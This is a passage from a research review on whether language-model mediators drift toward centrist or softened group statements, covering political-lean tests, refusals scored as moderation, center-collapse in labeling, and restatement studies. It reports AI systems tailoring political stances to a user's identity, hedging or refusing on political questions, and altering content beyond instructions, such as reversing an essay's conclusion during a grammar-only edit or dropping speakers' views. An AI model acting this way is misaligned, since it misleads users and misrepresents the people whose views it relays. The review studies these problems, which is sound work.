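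This tendency to vote no is an aversion to change and shouldn't count as centrism. A model that always votes no will agree with each party as often as that party recommends a no. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so the model will seem closer to the center-right regardless of what the proposals contain. In a mediator, the same tendency would favor people who prefer the status quo. If five people all wanted a higher minimum wage, it would pull the group statement toward keeping the current wage, which none of them supports.

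Barmettler suggests that a milder version of this habit could explain the general shift, because concrete trade-offs may lead models to reject more proposals. This doesn't fit the other six models very well, since they also shifted despite voting yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals.

Memory is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 97.9% of the proposals, and it may have read about many of the results in its training text. Barmettler argues that even perfect memory couldn't explain the shift, because knowing the result of a vote doesn't determine which party's recommendation the model will match. That is wrong if the model repeats the results, because it will then agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. In a political system built on consensus, parties near the center are likely to win most often.

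Votes held after a model's release provide a partial check on the effect of memory, since the model can't have read about them in training. Cohere's Command A matched the popular result in 80% of votes held before its release and 75% of those held after. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so even a large effect of memory could have gone undetected.

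The language of the question also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. A researcher's conclusion about how resistant Mistral is to change could therefore have depended on which language they used.

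The study included no base models, so it can't show what tuning did. Among the eight tuned models, how left-wing a model scored on the questionnaire did not predict whether it would vote more like the left or the right on specific laws.

### Refusals that look like centrism

Researchers can also mistake a model's refusal to take a position for a moderate position. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) separates whether an AI system takes a position at all (engagement) from which position it takes (stance). The study used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of the conversations, a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the stances on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in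 all cases). They classed a reply as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either.

Many audits score a refusal at the midpoint of the scale, which makes systems that seldom answer look moderate. If the midpoint is 5 and a system refuses 80 times out of 100 and scores 9 the other 20 times, its average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. GPT-5.5 refused to take a position in 7% of its replies about abortion, while the other five systems refused in 76% to 100% of theirs.

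DeepSeek's average looked moderate for this reason. When it answered, its average stance was 0.1 for strongly conservative users and as high as 8.2 for other groups. Claude refused nearly everyone but answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time. Google's Gemma refused everyone. All three would look centrist on average, although only Gemma treated all users alike.

Two versions of a model can also have similar averages but answer users differently. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives but no longer gave liberals strongly liberal answers.

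The systems did not take a middle position on every subject. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, every system's average stance on climate change was at least 9.6 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. When Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, GPT, Claude and Grok almost always took a side. The systems seem to be cautious about politics in particular, which fits a deliberate policy by their developers better than a general tendency to hedge learned from raters.

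The evidence is less clear for the three systems with downloadable weights. They avoided the pizza question about nine times out of ten unless the user had already stated a preference. Timoneda draws no conclusion from these results because the language models that scored the replies often disagreed about them. Together with Llama's reply about steak, these results are at least a reason to test hedging on more nonpolitical subjects.

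Users' politics may have less influence in ordinary use than in scripted conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions with and without its memory of their past chats. In the preliminary results, memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and their tone did not change substantially.

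### Can a left-leaning model make people more moderate?

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that chatbots, unlike social media, nudge people from extreme positions toward moderate views closer to those of experts. According to an UnHerd article that called his analysis questionable at best, it labeled ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek center-left and Grok center-right.

Other tests support the center-left label for most models. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-played conversations, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that a Washington Post test found ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides.

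A center-left model could still have the moderating effect that Burn-Murdoch describes. Suppose a model is at −1 on a scale from −5 (left) to 5 (right), and everyone who talks to it moves a little closer to its position. People at −5 and 5 both become less extreme, but people at 0 move left, and so does the average of any group that started out balanced. It could therefore be accurate to say both that chatbots make people more moderate and that they push people to the left.

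It is doubtful that chatbots normally change people's views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, an expanded version of their comparison with legislators and voters, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report that models changed people's views when told to argue for one side. They detected no effect when the models talked naturally, and their results rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter.

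The choice of test can change whether a model is classed as centrist, even when the models and the method stay the same. Ten of the eleven tests that Rozado used gave broadly consistent results, showing a left lean, but the Nolan Test classed most of the same chat models as centrist.

Mediators write free text and can hedge, so forced-choice tests are a poor guide to what they will write. The open-ended tests are more like mediation, and in Tam's comparison the tuned model took sides much less than its base model. But even these tests measure a model's own position, while a mediator has to report other people's. A model that takes no position on whether abortion should be legal might still report accurately that eight of a group's ten members think it should be.

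## Whether models rate claims as more centrist or more agreed than they are

A mediator has to rate claims correctly to report accurately that eight of ten people agree. Researchers have tested language models on judging where a text lies between left and right and on estimating how many people agree with a claim. Only estimates of agreement can directly test the third link, that tuned models overestimate support for soft claims compared with blunt ones. But mistakes about left and right could lead to a similar error, because a mediator that mistook a partisan demand for a centrist one might offer it as common ground.

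### Labeling news articles

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 news articles as left, center or right. The reference labels were split evenly among the three categories, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 48%, followed by GPT-5 at 47.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 got 37%, and Ministral 3 did no better than guessing.

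All five commercial models labeled articles "center" too often, a pattern that Kennedy and colleagues call center-collapse. Three of the four open models did the same to a lesser extent. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to place articles too far to the right. In Tam's comparison, tuning made this model's own writing much more neutral. If Kennedy and colleagues used the tuned version, as seems likely, a model can write neutrally without labeling other people's writing as neutral.

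"Center" may also be a reasonable answer when the reference label disagrees. The instructions in *The explanation makes sense* (2026), another news-labeling study, define center as either showing no significant bias or balancing left and right perspectives. A plain report of a court ruling and a debate between two columnists would both fit, though neither argues for a moderate policy. Ceron and colleagues found that the documents their classifier called neutral were mostly not about politics. Extra "center" labels could therefore mean that models miss subtle slant rather than that they mistake partisan claims for moderate ones.

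The labels also don't always depend on what an article argues. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for analyzing news coverage, reports that the tool's language model linked climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans, regardless of what the article argued.

Uncertainty can also lead a model to choose the middle. Suppose a model can't determine whether a claim is "left", "center" or "right", and all three labels are equally likely. If it guesses "left", the correct label is equally likely to be zero, one or two steps away, so its average error is one step. If it guesses "center", the correct label is at most one step away, and its average error is two thirds of a step. Both guesses are correct a third of the time, but a model that has learned to avoid large errors will choose "center" even if it has no bias toward centrist views.

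Models do something similar in a task unrelated to politics. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock, and score the drawing from 0 to 5. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT, Gemini and Claude models score 597 drawings. All of them avoided the ends of the scale, often giving a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. GPT-5 still did this after the researchers showed it thirty scored examples, five for each score. The best image models trained specifically on clock drawings matched the true spread of scores much more closely.

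Some of the center-collapse may come from this general avoidance of extreme ratings. A mediator that also avoided extremes would underestimate support for claims nearly everyone accepts and overestimate it for claims hardly anyone accepts. It would make both errors however the claims were worded, so telling people to write more bluntly or softly wouldn't help.

### Slanted summaries that come out centrist

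In a second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues asked the models for short summaries of 1,000 other articles, again split evenly among the three labels. Each model wrote four versions of every summary: faithful, centrist, left-slanted and right-slanted. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled them all. The table shows the percentage of summaries that got the requested label or, for the faithful ones, the original article's label.

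| Model | Left slant | Centrist | Right slant | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 | 43.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 | 40.8 |

When a summary missed the requested slant, Gemini usually called it centrist and rarely assigned it to the opposite side.

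The high centrist scores are weak evidence of skill because Gemini was one of the models that overused "center" in the first experiment. A judge that labeled everything "center" would give every model 100% in the centrist column, 0% in both slanted columns and 33% in the faithful one. Gemini's agreement score in the first experiment implies that it matched only about 47% of the reference labels when it read whole articles, so the faithful summaries may have lost very little of the original slant despite their low scores.

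Gemini's tendency can't explain the differences between models, though, because Gemini judged them all. It recognized a left slant in 95% of Grok's summaries and 12% of Qwen's, so Qwen's must have been less clearly slanted. Qwen may have been cautious, or it may have had trouble following the instruction because it is a small model. All the models also scored lower on right-slanted summaries than on left-slanted ones. Either they wrote milder right-wing text or Gemini was worse at recognizing it. Having people rate the same summaries could show which.

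Kennedy and colleagues first suggest, as one possible explanation, that safety training may have taught models to prefer safe, centrist language. Their conclusion goes further and says that safety alignment strongly shapes political framing. They tested no base models, so their evidence doesn't support that stronger claim.

Kennedy and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a single cause. Grok wrote the most slanted summaries, which they attribute to looser safety rules. But in the labeling experiment, Claude and GPT-5 used "left" and "right" more often than Grok did. If the same caution explained both results, Grok should have favored the center least in both experiments.

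### Neutral answers and decisive judgments

Models that sound neutral in conversation can be quite decisive when they have to judge. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, including 100 from the debate website ProCon, such as whether the DREAM Act is good for America. They put each model in several roles:

- Answering the question itself, with the option of calling it debatable.
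- Comparing two arguments of up to 100 words, one for each side, with the option of a tie.
- Scoring each argument separately from 0 to 10, where equal scores counted as neutral.
- Judging a three-round debate between two copies of itself, again with the option of a tie.

The table shows how often each model was neutral on the ProCon questions, in percent.

| Model | Answering | Comparing | Scoring | Judging a debate |
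|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0.3 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0.3 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

A judge that picks a winner isn't necessarily taking a political side. The judging criteria included helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a judge might choose the better argument for a position it wouldn't otherwise endorse. A tie doesn't always indicate neutrality either. GPT-4o gave a bare "yes" and a bare "no" equal scores on 95% of the ProCon questions, but only because it gave almost all of them the lowest score for being so short. Still, changing the debater models barely affected how often a judge declared a tie, so the decisiveness seems to come mostly from the judge.

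When answering questions, GPT-4o was neutral partly because it had a neutral option, much as people choose middle answers more often in surveys that offer them. When the researchers removed the option, its neutral answers fell from 85% to 31% on questions where websites give conflicting evidence, such as whether Adam and Eve were real people, but only from 94% to 78% on the ProCon questions. Having the option wasn't enough to make a model neutral, since the judges could declare ties but seldom did.

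GPT-4o also stayed neutral on matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Removing the neutral option lowered its share of neutral answers only from 97% to 89%. Companies' rules on political balance don't cover matters of taste, so this neutrality looks more like a general habit than a result of those rules. But GPT-4o itself classified the answers in the version without the neutral option, and Timoneda found that the newer GPT-5.5 readily took sides on pineapple pizza.

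A mediator that chooses between two drafts works much like these judges, so its developers shouldn't assume that it will favor centrist positions just because the underlying chatbot does. However, the study can't show whether judges prefer moderate wording, because they only compared one side's argument with the other's. Adding a third text that argues both sides have a point would test this directly.

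### Estimating how many people agree

Some widely accepted claims, such as the stock-trading ban, aren't centrist, so tests of "center" labels can't show how well a model estimates agreement.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked people and 35 tuned models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether they thought most other people would. The statements included aphorisms, everyday facts and claims from political campaign emails. On average, about 23 people answered both questions for each statement.

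They gave each statement a score that combines how united people are with how well they predict the majority view:

- consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|
- awareness = share who correctly predict the majority view
- score = √(consensus × awareness)

Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected most others to agree. Consensus is 2 × |0.864 − 0.5| = 0.73, awareness is 0.95, and the score is 0.83. To score a model, the researchers treated its probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. GPT-3.5 had a 95% probability of agreeing with the statement but only a 40% probability of saying most others would, for a score of 0.60.

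Across all the statements, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, and GPT-4o's had only 0.13. The human scores were noisy, but two random halves of the human sample still had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the human scores. The score can't reveal a bias toward soft claims, because a statement that nearly everyone rejects scores the same as one that nearly everyone supports.

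Most models' probabilities were close to 0 or 1, while people's opinions were much more spread out. This difference does not show that the models exaggerated agreement. If 57% of people accept a claim, a well-informed model asked whether most people would agree should answer "yes" with near certainty. Distinguishing 57% agreement from 95% requires asking for a percentage.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that instruction and preference tuning pushed the probabilities to the extremes, while Kennedy and colleagues suspect that safety training pushed labels to the center. Both could be right if tuning makes a model settle on one answer, which might be "center" when there are three labels and "yes" or "no" when there are two. But neither group compared tuned models with their base models.

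A bigger worry for mediation is that the models gave the same answer for themselves and for most people about 90% of the time. If a model attributes its own opinions to others, its political lean will bias its estimates of the group's views. But the two answers sometimes differed, as they did for 14 of the 35 models on whether governments should offer illegal immigrants a path to citizenship.

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to estimate, in percentages, how each of 20 demographic groups had answered 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. They also tried a more common method, in which the model plays one member of the group at a time and answers the question 20 times.

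Asking GPT-4o mini to estimate percentages gave a more accurate average than having it play individuals in 73% of the 1,680 comparisons. When it played individuals, its answers were far too uniform, which would make a group look much more united than it was, while its percentage estimates made opinion slightly too spread out. On a yes-or-no question, such an estimate is too close to 50%, such as 75% when the real figure is 80%. A mediator could therefore overstate or understate a group's agreement depending on how its designers ask for the estimate. The model may also have seen summaries of the survey in training, since the results came out before its training data ended.

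Models can also be accurate about averages but inaccurate about a particular group. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predicted Americans' average judgments of everyday behavior better than nearly every individual participant did. But a follow-up covering 90 societies, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), found that models understated how much norms differ between societies. A group of five people can differ from the national average much more than a country differs from its neighbors.

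People often misjudge agreement as well. Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people think only 43% would. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate this perceived share in 125 countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 15. Gemini and GPT-4o mini overestimated how well people know each other's views.

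A mediator should report the 69%, but a model trained on what people write about each other might have learned the 43%. News coverage could contribute to this underestimate. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) considers whether coverage that balances both sides leads people to think that opinion is evenly split on policies that two thirds support. If so, a base model could learn to treat popular claims as contested before any preference tuning.

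Public discussion can also hide what people think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated discussions in which 16 of 20 AI agents privately opposed a rule. Depending on the language model, 64% to 94% of these opponents sounded neutral or supportive in public. If people do the same, a mediator that reads only their discussion will underestimate the opposition. Collecting opinions privately would avoid much of this problem.

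### Cautious advice where a community agrees

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared models with a community that often reaches a blunt consensus. The study gave four small, inexpensive models 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared their replies with the top-voted human comments. It measured the advice by counting words:

- leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words)

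Leave words include "break up", "divorce" and "run", and stay words include "communicate", "forgive" and "compromise". On 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used leave-oriented language, the top comments had a leave ratio of 0.87, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57.

These ratios are shares of words, so they don't mean that people urged leaving in 87% of cases. A reply such as "Leave him. You can't communicate or compromise with someone like that" clearly advises leaving, but its leave ratio is only 1/3. However, two people who compared 50 pairs of replies confirmed the general direction. Whenever both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favored leaving, they agreed on which reply favored it more.

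Van Nuenen argues that the models limit how directive they are no matter how clear the case is. The data only partly support this, because the models did respond to clearer cases. Their leave ratios rose by 0.14 to 0.20 from the full set of posts to the 153 high-agreement ones, compared with 0.29 for the top comments. The selection method also helped widen this gap, because a post qualified as high-agreement only if its comments contained a lot of leave-oriented language.

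The models were cautious even when they classified a situation as harmful. On the 891 posts that all four classified this way, their average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community. When van Nuenen asked them to reply as a member of the forum would, the gap in leave ratios narrowed by 38%, so they evidently had more information about the community's views than their normal advice reflected.

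Nobody asked the models how many commenters would recommend leaving, so the study measures their advice, not their estimates of agreement. A model could suggest a calm conversation and still estimate correctly that 80% of the forum would say "leave". Van Nuenen considers safety training the most plausible cause of the caution, but acknowledges that the study can't rule out the original training text or general training as an assistant.

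### The missing matched-pair test

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that changes only the wording of a claim, asks a model how many people would agree with each version, and checks the estimates against a poll. One may exist, but as far as these searches show, the third link is untested in the form that matters for mediators.

The nearest experiment is in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which simulated survey respondents who read differently framed news about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. The framing had shifted real people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but it shifted simulated respondents' answers by 0.64 with Alibaba's Qwen and 0.45 with Google's Gemma. A method designed to make the simulated respondents more realistic reduced these shifts, but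 they were still several times larger than in real people.

If models overreact to soft wording in the same way, they would exaggerate the difference in support between soft and blunt versions of a claim. But a news frame usually changes both the tone and what people think about. The models also played individual respondents, and Gong and colleagues showed that this can give very different results from asking for a percentage. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* therefore gives a reason to run the matched-pair test but can't replace it.

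Some evidence suggests that models could do well on such a test. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations based on language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. The difference between how people answer soft and blunt versions of a poll question is this kind of result.

Researchers could poll people on newly written pairs of claims, since models may have memorized the results of famous experiments such as the one on "welfare". They could then use Gong and colleagues' method to have each released stage of OLMo 3 estimate the percentage of people who agree with each claim. If the instruction-tuned version overestimated support for the soft claims as much as the final model did, preference tuning would not be the cause.

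## Whether models soften what they are asked to restate

A mediator could estimate support for every claim perfectly and still misrepresent a group by toning down what its members wrote. The fourth link is the claim that models do this. Researchers have tested this claim by having models edit essays, relay messages, and summarize news articles, party positions and parliamentary debates.

The models in these studies often made strong language milder. But they also made cautious language firmer, left out views for reasons that had little to do with tone, and sometimes changed a position without moving it toward the middle.

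### Three ways to make an opinion milder

Suppose a member of the group discussing the minimum wage writes, "It's a disgrace. Raise the minimum wage to $20 in January, and close down any firm that cheats." A mediator could make this opinion milder by softening the words, omitting a view or changing the position.

| Route | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Softer words | "Low pay is a concern. The minimum wage should rise to $20 in January, and firms that cheat should have to close." |
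| Omitted view | "It's a disgrace. Raise the minimum wage to $20 in January." |
| Changed position | "It's a disgrace. Raise the minimum wage gradually, and fine any firm that cheats." |

The version with softer words keeps both demands, so the person who wrote the original would probably sign it, though they might find it weak. The version that omits a view would pass a fact-check because it contains nothing false. The version that changes the position misrepresents the original most, but a test that scored only tone would miss this because the version sounds just as angry. A mediator can also soften the words, omit a view and change the position all at once, as in "Workers deserve fairer pay."

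Leaving something out can also make an opinion harsher. If the author had added "but give small shops a year to adjust", a mediator that dropped those words would make the opinion blunter.

### Bold and cautious texts end up sounding alike

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash play the telephone game with itself. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that made roughly the same points with different degrees of confidence, from calling the connection speculative to calling weight loss a "biological certainty". The model read a text and passed on the important parts to a fresh copy of itself, which did the same, for 100 relays. The researchers ran 100 of these chains for each text.

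On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, the range had shrunk from 4.81 to 0.60, and all the texts scored around 4.4. The five most assertive texts lost between 1.29 and 2.60 points, while the four least assertive gained between 0.51 and 1.78.

A preference for moderate wording would explain only part of this. It would soften the bold texts but leave the cautious ones alone, since caution makes wording more moderate. Gemini seems instead to have pulled every text toward a middling level of confidence. A mediator that did the same would tone down "close down any firm that cheats", but it would also turn "I'm not sure, but maybe $20 is too much" into a firmer view than its author holds.

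A mediator usually restates an opinion only once or twice, but the researchers first scored assertiveness after ten relays, so the study can't show how far it shifts that early. The possible shift can be roughly estimated. If every relay closed the same share of the remaining gap, each would close about 2% of it, and two would close about 4% of the original gap. If all the convergence happened at a steady rate in the first ten relays, each would close about 19% of the remaining gap, and two would close about 34% of the original.

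The larger estimate may be more accurate, since other features of the texts disappeared early. In a separate test with a news article about library renovations, two thirds of the 26 tracked details were gone within 20 relays. Hedges had a half-life of a single relay, although the article contained only two.

Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious (4.42 against 3.78 on a 7-point scale) or bold (4.31 against 3.42). This gives some support to the first link, because if raters find middling confidence more credible, their ratings could train a model to write that way. But relaying changed more than the level of confidence, so readers may have been responding to something else, such as polish.

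### One rewrite for a human reader

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote five social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each dominated by one emotion. After the 100 relays, they asked Gemini to rewrite the message for a human reader. The table shows the percentage of texts in which another language model still identified the original emotion as the main one.

| Original emotion | After 10 relays | After 100 relays | After the rewrite for a human |
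|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 100 | 89 | 92 |
| Anger | 99 | 94 | 59 |
| Anxiety | 100 | 96 | 27 |
| Hope | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Disgust | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Anger and anxiety remained after 100 relays between copies of the model, but a single rewrite for a person removed anger from about a third of the texts and anxiety from most of them. Hope usually replaced them. Mediators write for people, so the rewrite resembles their work more than the relays do. A mediator might likewise make the furious writer of the minimum-wage opinion sound optimistic.

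Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader triggers behavior the model learned when it was trained to be helpful. This explanation would fit preference tuning well, but they didn't test it. People tend to soften bad news when they pass it on, and a model could have learned this from ordinary text. The rewrite also started from messages that had already been relayed 100 times, so rewriting the original posts might have given a different result.

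The whole study used one model with one relay instruction. Another model might settle at a different level of confidence, or treat anger differently.

### Party positions and news articles

Before elections, millions of Germans and Dutch people compare parties using official questionnaires, in which each party explains its position on each question. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave explanations from the 2025 elections to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash and asked where each party stood. Three smaller language models then judged whether each reply captured the party's position and whether it softened the party's rhetoric, among other things.

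When the evidence was clear, the replies scored about 97% overall. Softened rhetoric was the most common problem among the impartiality criteria, affecting between 9% and 17% of replies, depending on the judge. The models mostly kept the party's position but used softer words that lost some of its force.

The softening varied across German parties, with the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke standing out most. It depended partly on who was speaking. When the researchers replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", GPT softened the rhetoric less, and the AfD's results improved the most. This counts against the sixth link, that models respond to wording alone. Leaving out authors' names might therefore help a mediator, although an opinion can reveal its author's politics even without a name.

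The softening may be smaller than it looks. A language model had first rewritten the parties' explanations in a standard format, which made them longer and more intense. Some of the softening may therefore only have brought the text back toward what the parties wrote. The judges also disagreed more about softening than about the other impartiality questions. In the Dutch data, the pattern appeared only when the models answered in English.

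Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on news summaries in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and summarized each one with the built-in features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. GPT-5.2 rated the articles and summaries from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right). The table shows how often a slanted article got a less slanted summary.

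| Browser | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 34% | 53% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% |
| Comet | 21% | 19% |
| Average | 28.3% | 33.3% |

The browsers wrote slanted summaries of 5.3% of the neutral articles. An average browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles and added a slant to about 440. That is a clear tendency toward neutrality, but about 70% of slanted articles kept their slant. These browsers were writing ordinary summaries, whereas Kennedy and colleagues' models had often written centrist summaries even when asked for a slant.

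A summary can be less slanted without softening the article's position. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that a text merely describes. "The columnist argues that Congress should abolish the minimum wage" could therefore count as neutral, even though it states the columnist's position exactly. Some of the reduction in slant may come from this switch from arguing to reporting, which a good summary should make.

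Other summaries did weaken the argument. Comet reported that one article called it misleading to blame Trump, while Edge wrote that the same article discussed whether Trump was responsible and argued that a critic had oversimplified the facts. Edge also introduced 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles as "neutral", compared with 1.9% for pro-Democratic ones. A mediator that softened one side's opinions more than the other's, as Edge did, would tilt the group statement while making each opinion look more balanced.

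GPT-5.2 agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a small sample, so labeling errors could explain some of the changes, but probably not the large differences between browsers, because all three summarized the same articles. Those differences may come from the underlying models or from instructions the companies added.

The browsers' summaries reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and almost never added any. They reduced fear in 21.2% of fearful articles, but added it to 11.7% of articles that had none. Xia and colleagues examined some of the summaries that added fear and found that they had mostly condensed criticism or threats into direct claims and weakened the hedges around them. One article spent 20 paragraphs on the government's promised "DOGE dividend checks", with quotes from both sides. Its summaries opened by stating that the checks were almost certainly not coming.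 A mediator that has to fit five opinions into two sentences may make some of them blunter for the same reason.

### Views that go missing

The browser audit is less informative about omissions. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, but this measure covers only what is in the summary, so a summary that left out half the argument could still score 100%.

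Ghafouri and Ferrara tested omission with a text that described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained. Language that signals balance, such as "however" and "trade-off", fell by 63%, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. The number of perspectives and the amount of balance language both fell fastest in the first 20 relays.

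The model often replaced phrases that make a text sound balanced, such as "some people argue", with lists of principles and considerations. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for moderate wording. Readers' agreement that the text presented multiple perspectives fairly also fell, from 5.90 to 4.85 on a 7-point scale.

The method probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers counted a perspective as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, so a good paraphrase could count as an omission. Telling the model to pass on "the important parts" also encourages it to shorten the text, and the library article shrank from 195 words to about 50. A mediator told to include every participant might keep more.

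The omissions didn't consistently favor one political side. In another test, the researchers relayed texts with four arguments each, about new housing or a controversial campus speaker. Arguments for kept 19% of their key terms, and arguments against kept 20%. The gap was larger between arguments the researchers had classed as strong, which kept 25%, and weak ones, which kept 14%. A mediator that filtered opinions this way would lose arguments that matter to a few people but seem minor to everyone else, which is a particular danger when it summarizes a mass consultation.

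Speaking order can also affect how summaries represent speakers. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. They then used another model to try to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. If it couldn't, the summary had probably left out or misrepresented that speaker.

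Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worse than those at the start or end. The two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, ignored many of the middle speakers entirely, while GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Speakers of languages other than English also generally fared worse, and left-of-center parties fared better than others. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias against middle speakers.

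Peters and colleagues found a similar effect of order when they added a second passage that contradicted a party's position. In the German data, GPT and Qwen often reported whichever passage came first as the party's view. Claude mentioned both without fully covering either.

The study by Cunningham and colleagues shows how a mediator could produce a bland statement without any preference for blandness, though it didn't measure whether the missing speeches were more extreme than the others. If the minimum-wage opinion were third of five, the mediator might omit its demand to close down firms because of where the opinion appeared in the list. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the opinions and running the mediator again. If the demand disappears only when it is in the middle, the order is responsible, but if it disappears wherever it is placed, the model may be omitting it because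 it is blunt.

### Essays that change their conclusions

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the group with access to the model, 28 people wrote most or all of the text themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

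The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays written without AI were neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 34%.

The increase is also weaker evidence of a changed position than it appears, because the researchers assigned access to the model at random but people chose how much to use it. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem.

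Some heavy users may also have asked for an essay without telling the model what they thought. A neutral essay would then be the model's own answer to the question, much like the balanced answers chatbots give about politics, and not a distortion of the user's view. This differs from mediation, where the model always receives an opinion to restate.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. A participant in a mediated discussion might likewise approve a well-written statement that doesn't sound like them.

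In a second experiment, the models started from finished essays, which is closer to restating. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays from 2021 that argued for or against self-driving cars, an expert's comments on each, and the students' own revisions. They gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some instructions asked for a general revision, while others asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

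Even with these narrow instructions, the models changed the essays more than the students had, and shifted them in a similar direction. One student had written that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude reversed the comparison, removed "perhaps", and added that the country wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The new ending implies that self-driving cars will come, which the student had not said.

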